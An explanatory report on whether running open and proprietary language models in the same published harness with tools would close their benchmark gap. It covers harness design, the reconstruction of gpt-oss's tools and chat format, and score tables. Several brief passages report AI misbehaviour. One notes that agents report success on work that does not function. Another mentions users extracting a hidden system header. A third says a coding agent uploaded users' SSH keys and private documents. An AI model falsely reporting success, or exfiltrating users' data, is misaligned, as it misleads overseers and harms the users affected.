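# Can a standard open harness with tools and code execution close the gap between open and proprietary language models?

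## The claim and the terms it rests on

An open-weight language model, or open model, has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. These parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Examples include GLM-5, the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A proprietary model, or closed model, such as Claude or OpenAI's main GPT series, is available only through its owner's products or paid interface. Closed models lead on most public tests, by a margin that analysts often measure in months.

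Vendors usually sell and test a model combined with web search, code execution and the software that runs them, rather than the model alone. Some people who build or study these systems think that much of proprietary models' lead comes from these additions, which vendors often don't disclose, and that the lead would shrink or disappear if every model ran in the same openly published software. Testing this idea requires care with the word "model", which people use for both the parameters and the whole product.

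*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. It defines a "closed model" as a whole system that takes in text, processes it with a hidden procedure containing one or more language models, and returns text. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023), a post addressed to researchers in language processing, uses a stricter definition of "open" that also requires documentation of the training data. The looser definition, weights that anyone can run, is enough for the question of tools, because whoever runs the weights also controls the harness and tools used with them.

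### How a tool call works

A language model generates text, and other software has to act on that text to run a program, open a web page or read a file. Engineers call this software a harness, though many papers use the term "scaffold".

Suppose a user asks for 4,817 × 362. The harness first assembles the model's input, which consists of standing instructions, the question, and a description of the available tools, such as one named "python" that accepts a line of code. The model could generate the digits of the answer directly, but it might get one wrong. A model trained to use tools will often generate a structured request instead, containing the tool's name and the line `print(4817 * 362)`. The code has not run yet. *Agent harnesses*, a guide from Modular, a company that makes software for running models, makes this distinction: "A request isn't an execution". The harness finds the request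 in the model's output, checks that the rules permit it, runs the line in an isolated environment and captures the printed result, 1743754. It then adds the result to the earlier text and calls the model again. This time the model generates an ordinary sentence containing the answer and no further request, so the harness stops and shows the sentence to the user.

That is one tool call, and searching the web or editing a file works the same way with a different tool. According to Claude Code Docs' *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode*, Claude normally requests a command, a file or an edit and reads each result before choosing its next step. In an experimental mode, it writes a short program that makes several calls in one go. The model's parameters are the same in both modes, and only the loop around the model differs.

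A real programming task can take dozens of such rounds. The harness has to cut or summarise long logs and file listings so that they don't crowd the original instructions out of the model's limited input. It also needs a rule for retrying when a tool times out or a request arrives garbled, because otherwise the whole task ends there. Models also report success on work that doesn't function, so a harness may run the tests before accepting the result. It also needs a limit to end a run that repeats the same failing step. Modular lists all of these problems as predictable failures of a model without a proper harness, and adds that a stronger model reduces some of them but still needs control flow, permissions and checks.

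*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, sorts these duties into six components: what the model observes, what enters its context, the control loop, the actions it can take, stored state, and verification. It represents an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩ of model and harness, and treats performance as a property of the pair.

A harness can make a large difference even when the tools stay the same. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own work on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI changed two things about how the harness handled context, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. The newsletter post *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed*, by rickhigh, attributes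 the gain to fixing a memory fault. The test's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to rediscover the rules each time. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of crudely truncating it. A test of learning over many turns is close to the best case for such a fix, and rickhigh found no source showing a similar gain on short tasks.

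### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the argument about the closed lead runs as follows.

1. Closed systems rely on tools, and on other parts of a harness, that their vendors do not fully disclose.
2. These tools add roughly as much to a closed system's score as separates it from the best open one.
3. Open models would gain at least as much from the same tools.
4. A shared open harness therefore closes the gap.

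The fourth is a conclusion, but people also assert it on its own, and it can be false even when the other three look plausible.

Raschka states the claim most clearly in *Components of A Coding Agent*. He thinks that the bare versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open GLM-5 have very similar capabilities, so the harness often makes the difference. He suspects that GLM-5 in a similar harness could perform on par with GPT-5.4 in Codex or Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the coding products of OpenAI and Anthropic, though he calls this speculative. He also adds the important qualification that some further training for the particular harness usually helps. For example, OpenAI maintained GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex as separate variants for a time.

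Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, makes a related point in an interview with Turing Post. He likens comparing open weights with a closed API to comparing an engine with a car, because tools, a harness, routing and sometimes several models sit behind the API. His objection leaves open how the models would rank inside the same system. *Open models are ready for agents. Their APIs are not*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, goes further and argues that the gap "is no longer about model quality" but about everything around the model. The post also promotes a software gateway built to fix this problem, and its claim covers "a large class" of products, not specifically the hardest tasks, on which evaluators usually measure frontier models.

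Two earlier works are often used to support the first premise, but neither attributes the lead to tools. Rogers objected that providers of closed models withhold the models' architecture, training data and "operations happening at inference time", meaning whatever the provider does between question and answer. The provider might edit both prompts and answers without outsiders being able to see the changes. She concluded that reviewers should not require comparisons with a system that is neither open nor reasonably reproducible. A closed model's result could still prove that some level of performance is attainable.

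*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B et al., 2024) rewrites 2,060 problems from MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 mathematics questions, as small programs that produce new versions with different numbers, so that a model cannot succeed by remembering the published answer. One original question gives the last 18 digits of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and asks for the missing first digit. A person solves it with a rule about divisibility by 9, but a system with a calculator can just multiply the numbers.

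The researchers expected open models to fail the altered versions of that question because they could confirm that these models ran without tools, and the open models did fail. They couldn't confirm this for closed models, and they listed tool use among the threats to their results. This uncertainty affects the comparison between the two groups, in which GPT-4 solved 10.8% of the benchmark in the original form and all three altered forms, while the best open model solved 4.3%. Among the 302 changing problems that GPT-4 got right every time, simple calculations were the most common type. The paper notes that this would be consistent with a built-in calculator, but it would be equally consistent with a model that had become decent at arithmetic.

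*Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, a 2026 essay, agrees that the best closed systems combine weights, harness, tools and serving infrastructure, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that this combination brings "massive returns on integration", which open models forgo because their developers design them for many different serving situations. If so, a harness loses part of its value when it is moved to another model, and the third premise fails. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, likewise expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up", but he objects that measuring the gap with a single number hides which capabilities each side covers. The average gap can look narrow while the gap on one kind of task, such as long programming work, remains wide.

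The second and third premises also lack a stated baseline for the tools an open model already has. Developers train open models to call tools too, and many published scores for these models were already obtained with tools. If an open model had search and a code interpreter in the original comparison, it can gain only the difference between its old harness and a better one. That may be much less than the difference between having tools and having none.

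### Three kinds of concealment

"Undisclosed tools" covers three situations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Companies advertise search and code execution in their chat products but disclose less about the details. Michaelov and colleagues list hidden instructions, filters, knowledge bases, user customisation and unseen reasoning steps as possible components, and say that most chat products prepend an undocumented prompt to the user's question. Rogers cites an early case in which ChatGPT users extracted a hidden header telling the model to answer factual questions concisely. Some companies now disclose more. Anthropic publishes part of Claude's instructions, and xAI keeps the prompts for its chat assistant, Grok, in a public repository, but a prompt is only one component of the product.

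Unpublished benchmark harnesses matter more for the argument because they produced the scores people use to compute the gap. A vendor reports a result "with tools" without saying which tools or what software ran them. OpenAI did this even for gpt-oss-20b, an open model, so outsiders had the weights but could not reproduce the score without reconstructing the missing tools and software. Disclosure can also be partial. For the ARC-AGI-3 result, OpenAI named the two settings it had changed, but rickhigh could find no cost per task, number of attempts or effort level (how much computation the model may spend on an answer). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the finding real and useful, but limits its own verified scores to runs without a special harness.

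The most serious suspicion is that providers secretly use tools behind the plain programming interface. An evaluator who supplies no tools may still receive an answer that the provider's servers produced with a calculator or a search engine, and a score labelled "without tools" would then be false. Almost nothing is known about whether this happens. Srivastava and colleagues called the matter unclear in 2024. Two years later, Michaelov and colleagues still saw no reliable way for an outsider to separate a closed system's language model from its other parts, a difficulty they call the credit assignment problem. Neither group reports a case of hidden tool use. A correct long multiplication would not prove it either, since a closed model may work through the calculation in reasoning that the user never sees. Secret tools behind a plain interface are therefore only a possibility, and the chat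 products and benchmark harnesses are better support for the first premise.

### Which vendors have published their harnesses

A model's native harness is the one its developer builds for it. Native harnesses for coding agents are less secret than they used to be, because several companies now publish theirs.

OpenAI's harness is Codex. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the agent loop and logic beneath all the Codex products, from the command line to the desktop application. On 14 August 2026, Bonamy and Choi listed the command-line program, the server that lets other applications drive the agent, and the developer kit as open-source components, but noted that "model access and managed services remain separate." The code has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. rickhigh found that it accepts models from other providers, including ones running on the user's own machine,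 if the server behind them imitates OpenAI's current interface.

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also released the source of its coding agent, Grok Build, on 15 July 2026. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) lists the agent loop, the tools for reading, editing and searching code, the terminal interface and the extension system, and says that users can compile the program and connect it to their own local models. Willison (2026) reports that a user had seen the program upload SSH keys, a password database and private documents, and supposes that the company released the code to regain trust.

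noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026) dates the opening of that company's repository to 13 August, under the equally permissive MIT licence. The design treats every part as replaceable, the model included. Its developer, DeepSeek, offers a minimal mode with only a shell (a tool for running commands) and a file editor, intended for benchmarking models. That comes close to what the argument calls for: a standard harness, meaning one published harness applied unchanged to every model in a comparison.

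Anthropic is the exception, although its code leaked in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that a release of Claude Code had exposed about 500,000 lines across some 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging. Competitors can study the leaked code, but the leak does not make the harness a supported common standard. Anthropic does publish the code of a separate developer kit, but according to rickhigh it works only with Claude models.

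Public code therefore weakens the first premise for coding agents, but it doesn't remove it. A vendor can publish its product's harness and use a different one to run its benchmarks. Some features that raise scores also run on the vendor's servers. Retained reasoning and summarising raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, but both are settings of OpenAI's paid interface, so a person who pairs the free Codex code with an open model does not get them.

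The argument then depends more on its third premise, that open models would benefit from the harness and its tools as closed models do. There are practical reasons to doubt this. According to Modular, not every open model works with every harness. The server must use the right conversation template and the right parser for tool requests, and the model must have learned the kind of tool use that the harness expects. In *Using Local Coding Agents*, Raschka runs open models in Codex and Claude Code and observes that developers have usually optimised a model primarily for one harness. When a model is tested in a different harness, a poor result may therefore reflect a bad fit, and even a good result may understate what the model could do in the harness it was optimised for.

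### What "closing the gap" can mean

A little notation keeps these possibilities apart. Let *S(M, H)* be the score of model *M* in harness *H* on a fixed test, at a fixed effort setting. Call the closed model *C* and its native harness *N*. The open model *O* has a score from some other harness, *B*. The published gap, in percentage points, is

$$S(C,N) - S(O,B).$$

Now move both models into a shared harness *K*. The gap becomes *S(C, K) − S(O, K)*, and subtracting the new gap from the old one gives the amount by which it has narrowed:

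$$\big[S(O,K) - S(O,B)\big] + \big[S(C,N) - S(C,K)\big].$$

The left bracket is what the open model gains from the move, and the right bracket is what the closed model loses. The gap narrows only if their sum is positive. If the closed model also gains, the right bracket is negative, and the open model has to gain more than the closed model for the gap to narrow.

Suppose a harness adds the same number of points to every model's score. Then *K* drops out of the sum, and the gap narrows by exactly the advantage that *N* had over *B*. A shared harness would remove an unfairness in the original comparison, and it would not matter which harness evaluators chose. The choice matters when some models gain more from a harness than others, which statisticians call an interaction. The integration argument implies an interaction that favours closed models in their native harnesses.

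The numbers below are invented. In every row the closed model starts at 70% in its native harness and the open model at 50% in its own, a published gap of 20 points.

| Invented case | Closed model in shared harness | Open model in shared harness | Gap in shared harness | Closed system as sold minus best open system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the open model gains | 70 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the closed model loses | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
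| Both gain equally | 78 | 58 | 20 | 12 |
| The closed model gains more | 82 | 56 | 26 | 14 |

The last two columns correspond to two meanings of "close the gap". One compares the models in the same harness, *S(C, K) − S(O, K)*. The other compares the closed system as its vendor sells it with the best system anyone can build around the open model, *S(C, N)* minus the highest available *S(O, H)*. A system here is the model together with its harness, tools and effort setting.

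The two comparisons can give very different results. If only the closed model loses points in the shared harness, the gap there halves even though the open model solves no more tasks, and a customer choosing between the products would notice no change. The gap in the shared harness widens to 26 points if the closed model gains more than the open one, yet the open system moves closer to the product on sale. It might not stay closer for long, since a vendor whose model scored 82 in someone else's harness would have good reason to adopt the improvement.

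The right comparison depends on its purpose. Someone asking how much capability comes from the weights needs to run both models in the same harness, and even then learns only how the models compare in that harness. A buyer needs a comparison with the product as sold. Michaelov and colleagues would accept that a researcher can, in principle, evaluate a closed system as a complete commercial product if its version stays fixed, but the result cannot explain why one system beats another.

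Raschka's conjecture compares products, each a model combined with a harness. He compares GLM-5 in a good harness with GPT-5.4 in Codex and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, where each closed model runs in its own developer's harness. An experiment that runs all three models in one plain harness could find a small gap without confirming his conjecture, because the closed models may score lower outside their own harnesses.

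## gpt-oss: published scores that depended on undisclosed tools

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b with about 117 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b with about 21 billion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified and the smaller one 60.7%. The benchmark has 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub, and the model must resolve each with a code change that passes tests it hasn't seen. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, which runs every model in the same plain harness, gpt-oss-120b scored 26%.

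The model card contains only part of what an outsider would need to explain the 36-point difference. OpenAI states that it used a terminal tool "similar to the Codex CLI", and that it trained the models to use a browser, a Python interpreter and functions supplied by developers. It published basic reference code for these tools, but not the harness behind the SWE-bench scores or the names and argument formats of the tools in that harness. Mavrin (2026) knew of no independent reproduction of the scores with tools as of March 2026, and attempted one in *In harmony with gpt-oss* by recovering the tools from the model itself.

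### Recovering the tools

In the leaderboard's logs, gpt-oss-120b called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness defined no such tool. `apply_patch` is the file-editing tool in Codex, and the model called it whenever it was about to edit a file, whether or not the tool existed. Mavrin concluded that the model had learned the tool in training. The failure disappeared after he copied the tool from the public Codex code into his own harness.

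He used the model's same tendency to look for other tools. From agent logs he extracted 5,683 records, each linking an intention and a passage of reasoning to the tool call that followed. He then gave the model 651 of the reasoning passages without any tool definitions and counted how often it called each tool. It called `container.exec`, which runs a shell command, in 4.8% of cases, `repo_browser.print_tree`, which lists a directory, in 3.4%, and `repo_browser.apply_patch` in 1.2%.

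Mavrin also asked the model 160 times to list its `repo_browser` tools. The answers contained more than 170 different names, most of which appeared in under 2% of the lists. To separate real tools from invented ones, he compared the lists with the calls the model had made in 1,201 samples without tool definitions.

| Tool | Share of lists naming it | Calls without a definition | Mavrin's verdict |
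|---|---|---|---|
| `print_tree` | 28.1% | 101 | Real |
| `search` | 34.4% | 11 | Real |
| `apply_patch` | 2.5% | 8 | Real |
| `open_file` | 44.4% | 3 | Real |
| `list_files` | 10.6% | 2 | Probably another name for `print_tree` |
| `read_file` | 25.0% | 1 | Probably another name for `open_file` |
| `delete_file` | 8.8% | 0 | Invented |
| `write_file` | 7.5% | 0 | Invented |

The model's descriptions were a poor guide to its behaviour. It listed `delete_file` more than three times as often as `apply_patch` but never called it. Some counts are very small, and those for `open_file` and `list_files` differ by only one call. However, the alternative names disappeared once Mavrin defined the main tools, which supports his grouping.

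Mavrin sampled the model again to find the argument formats. He asked it to call each tool by name, 405 times in all, and recorded the arguments in the 334 answers that contained a call. Nearly every `print_tree` call had a path and a depth. `search` calls almost always had a path and a query, but only about half had a maximum number of results, so he made that argument optional. When he asked for a description of the tools in prose, the model added three to ten plausible arguments per tool, such as `encoding` and `recursive`, that it never used in a call, and he discarded them.

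When Mavrin defined the recovered tools, the share of exploration prompts that produced a `print_tree` call rose from 29.4% to 98.6%, and the share of search prompts that produced a `search` call rose from 3.8% to 58.8%. Defining any sensible tool would probably cause some increase, and Mavrin reports no control with a made-up tool, so these figures are weaker evidence than the benchmark scores that followed. The model called the tools reliably only after Mavrin moved their definitions from the developer message, where OpenAI's guide puts them, to the system message, which comes before it.

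### The Harmony format

A model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, and a chat format marks where each message starts and who sent it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own format, called Harmony. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, explains that Harmony has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), while many other models use only two to four. Harmony also divides the model's output into three channels, which he had not seen in an open model before. Reasoning goes to the analysis channel, tool calls usually go to commentary, and the answer for the user goes to final.

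The model card includes an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The system message sets the reasoning effort and lists the valid channels, and the developer message defines a weather function. The model first writes a short note on the analysis channel that it needs the function. It then writes a message on the commentary channel, with the function named as the recipient in the header and the city in the body. A special marker at the end signals the harness to run the call. The developer message defines `get_current_weather`, but the model calls `get_weather`. This may only be a slip in the illustration, but a strict harness would reject the call over the mismatched name.

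Most harnesses communicate with models in Chat Completions, another OpenAI format. It stores a conversation as a list of messages with roles and puts tool calls in a separate field, but it has no equivalent of Harmony's channels. The software that serves gpt-oss therefore has to translate in both directions. If it misreads a header, a valid tool call can reach the harness as an error or as ordinary text, and the model loses a turn. Mavrin found no server that offered Harmony directly or let users define tools in it. OpenAI warns in its Harmony library documentation that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without the format.

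*ReCUBE* (2026), a separate benchmark of code generation in large repositories, ran gpt-oss-20b in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness that the SWE-bench leaderboard also uses, and counted about 25 format errors per task. The model never called the additional toolkit it was given. The paper called the model and the harness "fundamentally incompatible" and excluded the combination from its main results. That judgement seems too strong, because Mavrin built his own harness on mini-SWE-agent, and the loop worked well enough once he had replaced the message format and the tools.

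His version, the Harmony Agent, writes and reads Harmony tokens directly through OpenAI's library. It takes the tool's name from the message header and stops when the model generates a message on the final channel. It allows up to ten retries after malformed calls. Retries help because OpenAI recommends running gpt-oss at temperature 1, which is random enough that the model sometimes departs from the format.

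Errors in the serving software can lower scores even on tests that need no coding harness. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared companies that hosted gpt-oss-120b. On AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%. The lowest score came from a company that sells compressed models, so the weights had probably changed. Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% because an old version of its serving software ran the model at medium effort when high effort was requested. Azure scored 93.3% after Microsoft fixed this.

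### The reproduced scores

Mavrin tested gpt-oss-20b at two effort levels on SWE-bench Verified and one on AIME 2025. He calculated the 95% confidence intervals by resampling his results 1,000 times.

| Test | OpenAI's published score | Mavrin's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2% to 64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3% to 57.7% |
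| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5% to 95.0% |

All three published scores lie well inside the intervals, which shows that they are attainable with the public weights and open software. The match does not prove that Mavrin rebuilt OpenAI's harness exactly, because the SWE-bench intervals are more than eight points wide and a somewhat better or worse harness could have produced the same agreement.

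OpenAI also ran SWE-bench on a fixed subset of 477 tasks that worked on its own infrastructure, while Mavrin ran all 500. OpenAI's 60.7% for gpt-oss-20b would become 57.9% if the model had failed all 23 missing tasks, and 62.5% if it had solved them all. Mavrin's result falls between those two figures.

The other difference is that Mavrin retried some runs. At high effort, the model's reasoning often overflowed its limit of about 131,000 tokens, and he restarted those runs until the agent reached a final message. He did this regardless of whether the answer was correct, but it gave the model more attempts at tasks that would otherwise count as failures, so 60.4% is probably higher than the score from a single attempt would be. He doesn't report a single-attempt score, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it treated such runs. Mavrin applied the retry rule only at high effort, so the medium-effort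 result is the cleaner reproduction.

OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b scores 72.1% on AIME 2025 at medium effort without tools, so tools added about 18 points. At high effort, tools added only 7 points, raising the score from 91.7% to 98.7%. Longer reasoning evidently replaced much of what the tools contributed.

### How much of the 36 points comes from the harness

Mavrin calls the 36-point difference for gpt-oss-120b "the expected cost of harness mismatch". He inferred this from reproducing the scores of gpt-oss-20b, and never ran the larger model. The leaderboard has no entry for gpt-oss-20b, and he assumed it would score no higher than 26% there. He also changed the tools and the message format together, so his experiment can't show how much each contributed.

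Other settings may explain part of the difference. SWE-bench notes that its leaderboard runs with the 1.x versions of mini-SWE-agent read commands from the model's plain text, while the 2.x versions use proper tool calls. The maintainers caution that results from the two series aren't necessarily comparable. The 1.x runs also set the temperature to 0 where possible, whereas OpenAI recommends 1 for gpt-oss. On a related test, SWE-rebench, gpt-oss-120b nearly doubled its share of solved tasks at high effort. But OpenAI's published score for the model at low effort is 47.9%, about 22 points above the leaderboard's, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

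Later runs by other testers also make it unlikely that a single faulty run explains the shortfall. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b at 33.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* lists it at 37.6% in Claude Code, 32.6% in OpenCode and 23.4% in Pi. OpenCode and Pi are open harnesses that work with many models. All four results are at least 24 points below OpenAI's 62.4%. Red Hat recorded execution errors in fewer than 10% of the runs in each harness, so crashes explain little of the difference. The most plausible reason is that the harness has a large effect on the score, but nobody has yet published the direct test, which would be to run gpt-oss-120b in Mavrin's harness.

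### Devstral and Qwen

Mistral reported 68.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter open model, according to VentureBeat, but the model scores 56.4% on the public leaderboard. *Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI* (Mistral AI, 2025) reports 72.2% for the larger Devstral 2, which scored 62.8% when Vals AI ran it with mini-SWE-agent. Mistral released its own harness, Mistral Vibe, with the two models, so outsiders could start there to check the higher figures. These drops of 9 to 12 points are much smaller than the one for gpt-oss, but they would still move a model many places down a leaderboard.

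*How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) attributes a larger difference to a single tool. It describes an entry in Qwen's issue tracker by a developer who tried to reproduce the 53.5% that Qwen had published for its Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Pro. This harder test has a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. With only a shell, the developer's agent solved roughly 28%. Adding `str_replace`, a tool that replaces one passage of a file with another, raised the score to 50.7%, with a confidence interval that included Qwen's figure.

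Without such a tool, a model has to edit files through shell commands, where a misplaced quotation mark can spoil the change. Qwen had disclosed in a footnote to its model card that its internal harness had "bash + file-edit tools". It also wrote there that it had corrected some faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro before running it, so it may not have used quite the same test.

The Qwen figures need more caution than Mavrin's. They come second-hand from Sukhareva, who gives neither the developer's name nor the limits of the interval. They also fit poorly with results for the same model on SWE-bench Verified. Sukhareva puts Qwen's official score there at 2.4 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6's 79.6%, or 77.2%, while Vals AI measured 70.0% with only a shell. The lack of an editing tool would then have lowered the score by about 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 25 on SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro may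 require more difficult edits, or the developer's shell-only agent may have had some other fault.

Undisclosed software can also raise an open model's scores well above those its vendor reports. An independent researcher, posting on Qwen's Hugging Face page, reported 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen3.6-27B in Claude Code, compared with 67.8% in mini-SWE-agent. The setup included about 47,000 lines of closed-source code between the harness and the model, so outsiders can't tell what produced the gain. The researcher also published a strict score of 88.0%, which allowed no retries or repairs to the test environment. No such score is available for Mavrin's high-effort run.

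### Comparison with closed models

For gpt-oss, the size of the gap depends on which score is used for the open model. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it reported that its closed model o3 scored 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified. That is 43 points above the leaderboard's 26% for gpt-oss-120b, but fewer than 7 points above the 62.4% OpenAI reported for the same model. Anyone who compared o3's published score with the open model's leaderboard score would have mistaken a harness problem for a large difference in capability.

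Mavrin's work does not reduce the smaller gap, because the vendor's figure for gpt-oss-20b, which he matched, was already in the comparison with o3. His result supports the premise that undisclosed tools can add tens of points to a score, but in this case the model that used them was open.

gpt-oss also scored far below its published figures in plain, open harnesses, which counts against using just any standard harness. Closed models can lose points outside their native harnesses too, though the known losses are smaller. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a command-line terminal, Sukhareva cites 83.1% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 78.0% in the generic harness Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.8 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code. But in Vals AI's runs on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored higher in mini-SWE-agent (82.6%) than in Codex (76.4%).

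Some open models score well even in a plain harness. In September 2026 the open DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% in mini-SWE-agent at Vals AI, just behind the closed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. Scores this close to 100% can't separate the best models, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new ones. Even the 62.4% that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss is almost 35 points below the top score. The gpt-oss models are a year older and fairly small, so much of that gap reflects progress since 2025 and would remain even with the right tools and message format.

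## Maths and expert questions with and without tools

The SWE-bench scores for gpt-oss all come from runs with at least a shell, so they don't measure what the model can do without tools. Exam questions are easy to run both ways, because a model can answer them from its parameters alone or with web search and Python. The difference between the two scores is what the tools added.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the test for which vendors most often publish scores both with and without tools. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) introduced it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* because models had passed 90% on older tests. It has 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, and some include images. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the questions as multiple-choice or short-answer, each with one verifiable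 solution that a quick internet search should not turn up.

| Model | Type | Scores listed | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | February 2026 | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | February 2026 | 34.5 | 45.5 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | February 2026 | 30.8 | 43.2 | 12.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | February 2026 | 30.1 | 50.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | Open | February 2026 | 30.5 | 50.4 | 19.9 |
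| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | February 2026 | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | July 2026 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | July 2026 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | July 2026 | 44.5 | 58.0 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | July 2026 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 |
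| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | Open | October 2026 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |

The July scores come from *Kimi K3* (2026), in which Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, compares its new open model with four closed ones. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* copies the pair of scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro from DeepSeek's model card, and the pair for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's test setup. Most of the February scores are in Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE Full*. Those for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are in Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*, which lists them separately from the full-set scores, so they are more reliable for measuring the gain from tools than for ranking the models.

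With tools, the five open models gained 17 points on average and the eight closed models gained 10. In February, the closed Gemini 3 Pro led the open Kimi K2.5 by 7.4 points without tools but trailed it by 4.4 with them. Open models lost that lead the same month, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 53% with tools.

By July, closed models led both with and without tools. Claude Fable 5 was 9.8 points ahead of Kimi K3 without tools and 7.0 points ahead with them. The gap with tools falls to 3.0 points if we use DeepSeek V4 Pro's 60.0% as the best open result. If we use Claude Mythos Preview as the best closed model, the gap is 13.3 points without tools and 4.7 points with them.

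Claude Fable 5 keeps most of its lead over Kimi K3 when both models have tools. Tools added 9.7 points to Fable 5's score, almost exactly its lead without them, which fits the second premise of the tools argument well. But Kimi K3 gained only 2.8 points more than Fable 5 did.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's low starting score doesn't fully explain its larger gain. The gain equals 30% of the questions it missed without tools, compared with 21% for Claude Fable 5 and 22% for Kimi K3. DeepSeek's card doesn't describe the tools, so the largest gain among the newer models is also the hardest to check. As with gpt-oss, the model with undisclosed tools is an open one.

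### Python on maths and image questions

Competition maths no longer separates the leading models when they can run code. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that code execution raised Gemini 3 Pro from 95.0% to 100% on AIME 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 87.0% to 100%. Once several models score 100% with Python, the test can show only how much code execution raised each model's score.

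FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems from the research group Epoch AI, was once a popular example of the value of tools, because OpenAI's o3-mini reached 32% with Python in early 2025. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table doesn't give the tool setting and includes no open model, so it can't show how much Python contributed or how large the gap is between open and proprietary models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes many text-only tests in maths, science and coding as saturated.

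Some closed systems can't be run without tools. Google provided no API for Deep Think, so Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* had to use the Gemini app, where the model has code execution and web search built in.

Tests with images still leave some room. Moonshot AI measured or collected scores on four of them, with and without Python. A model can use Python to enlarge part of a picture, measure it, or calculate from the values it reads. The table below shows the best closed model's score minus Kimi K3's in each setting. The best closed model isn't always the same one.

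| Test | Subject | Gap without tools | Gap with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| CharXiv | Charts from research papers | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| MathVision | Maths problems with figures | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions with images | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| ZeroBench | Very hard visual puzzles | 0.0 | 5.0 |

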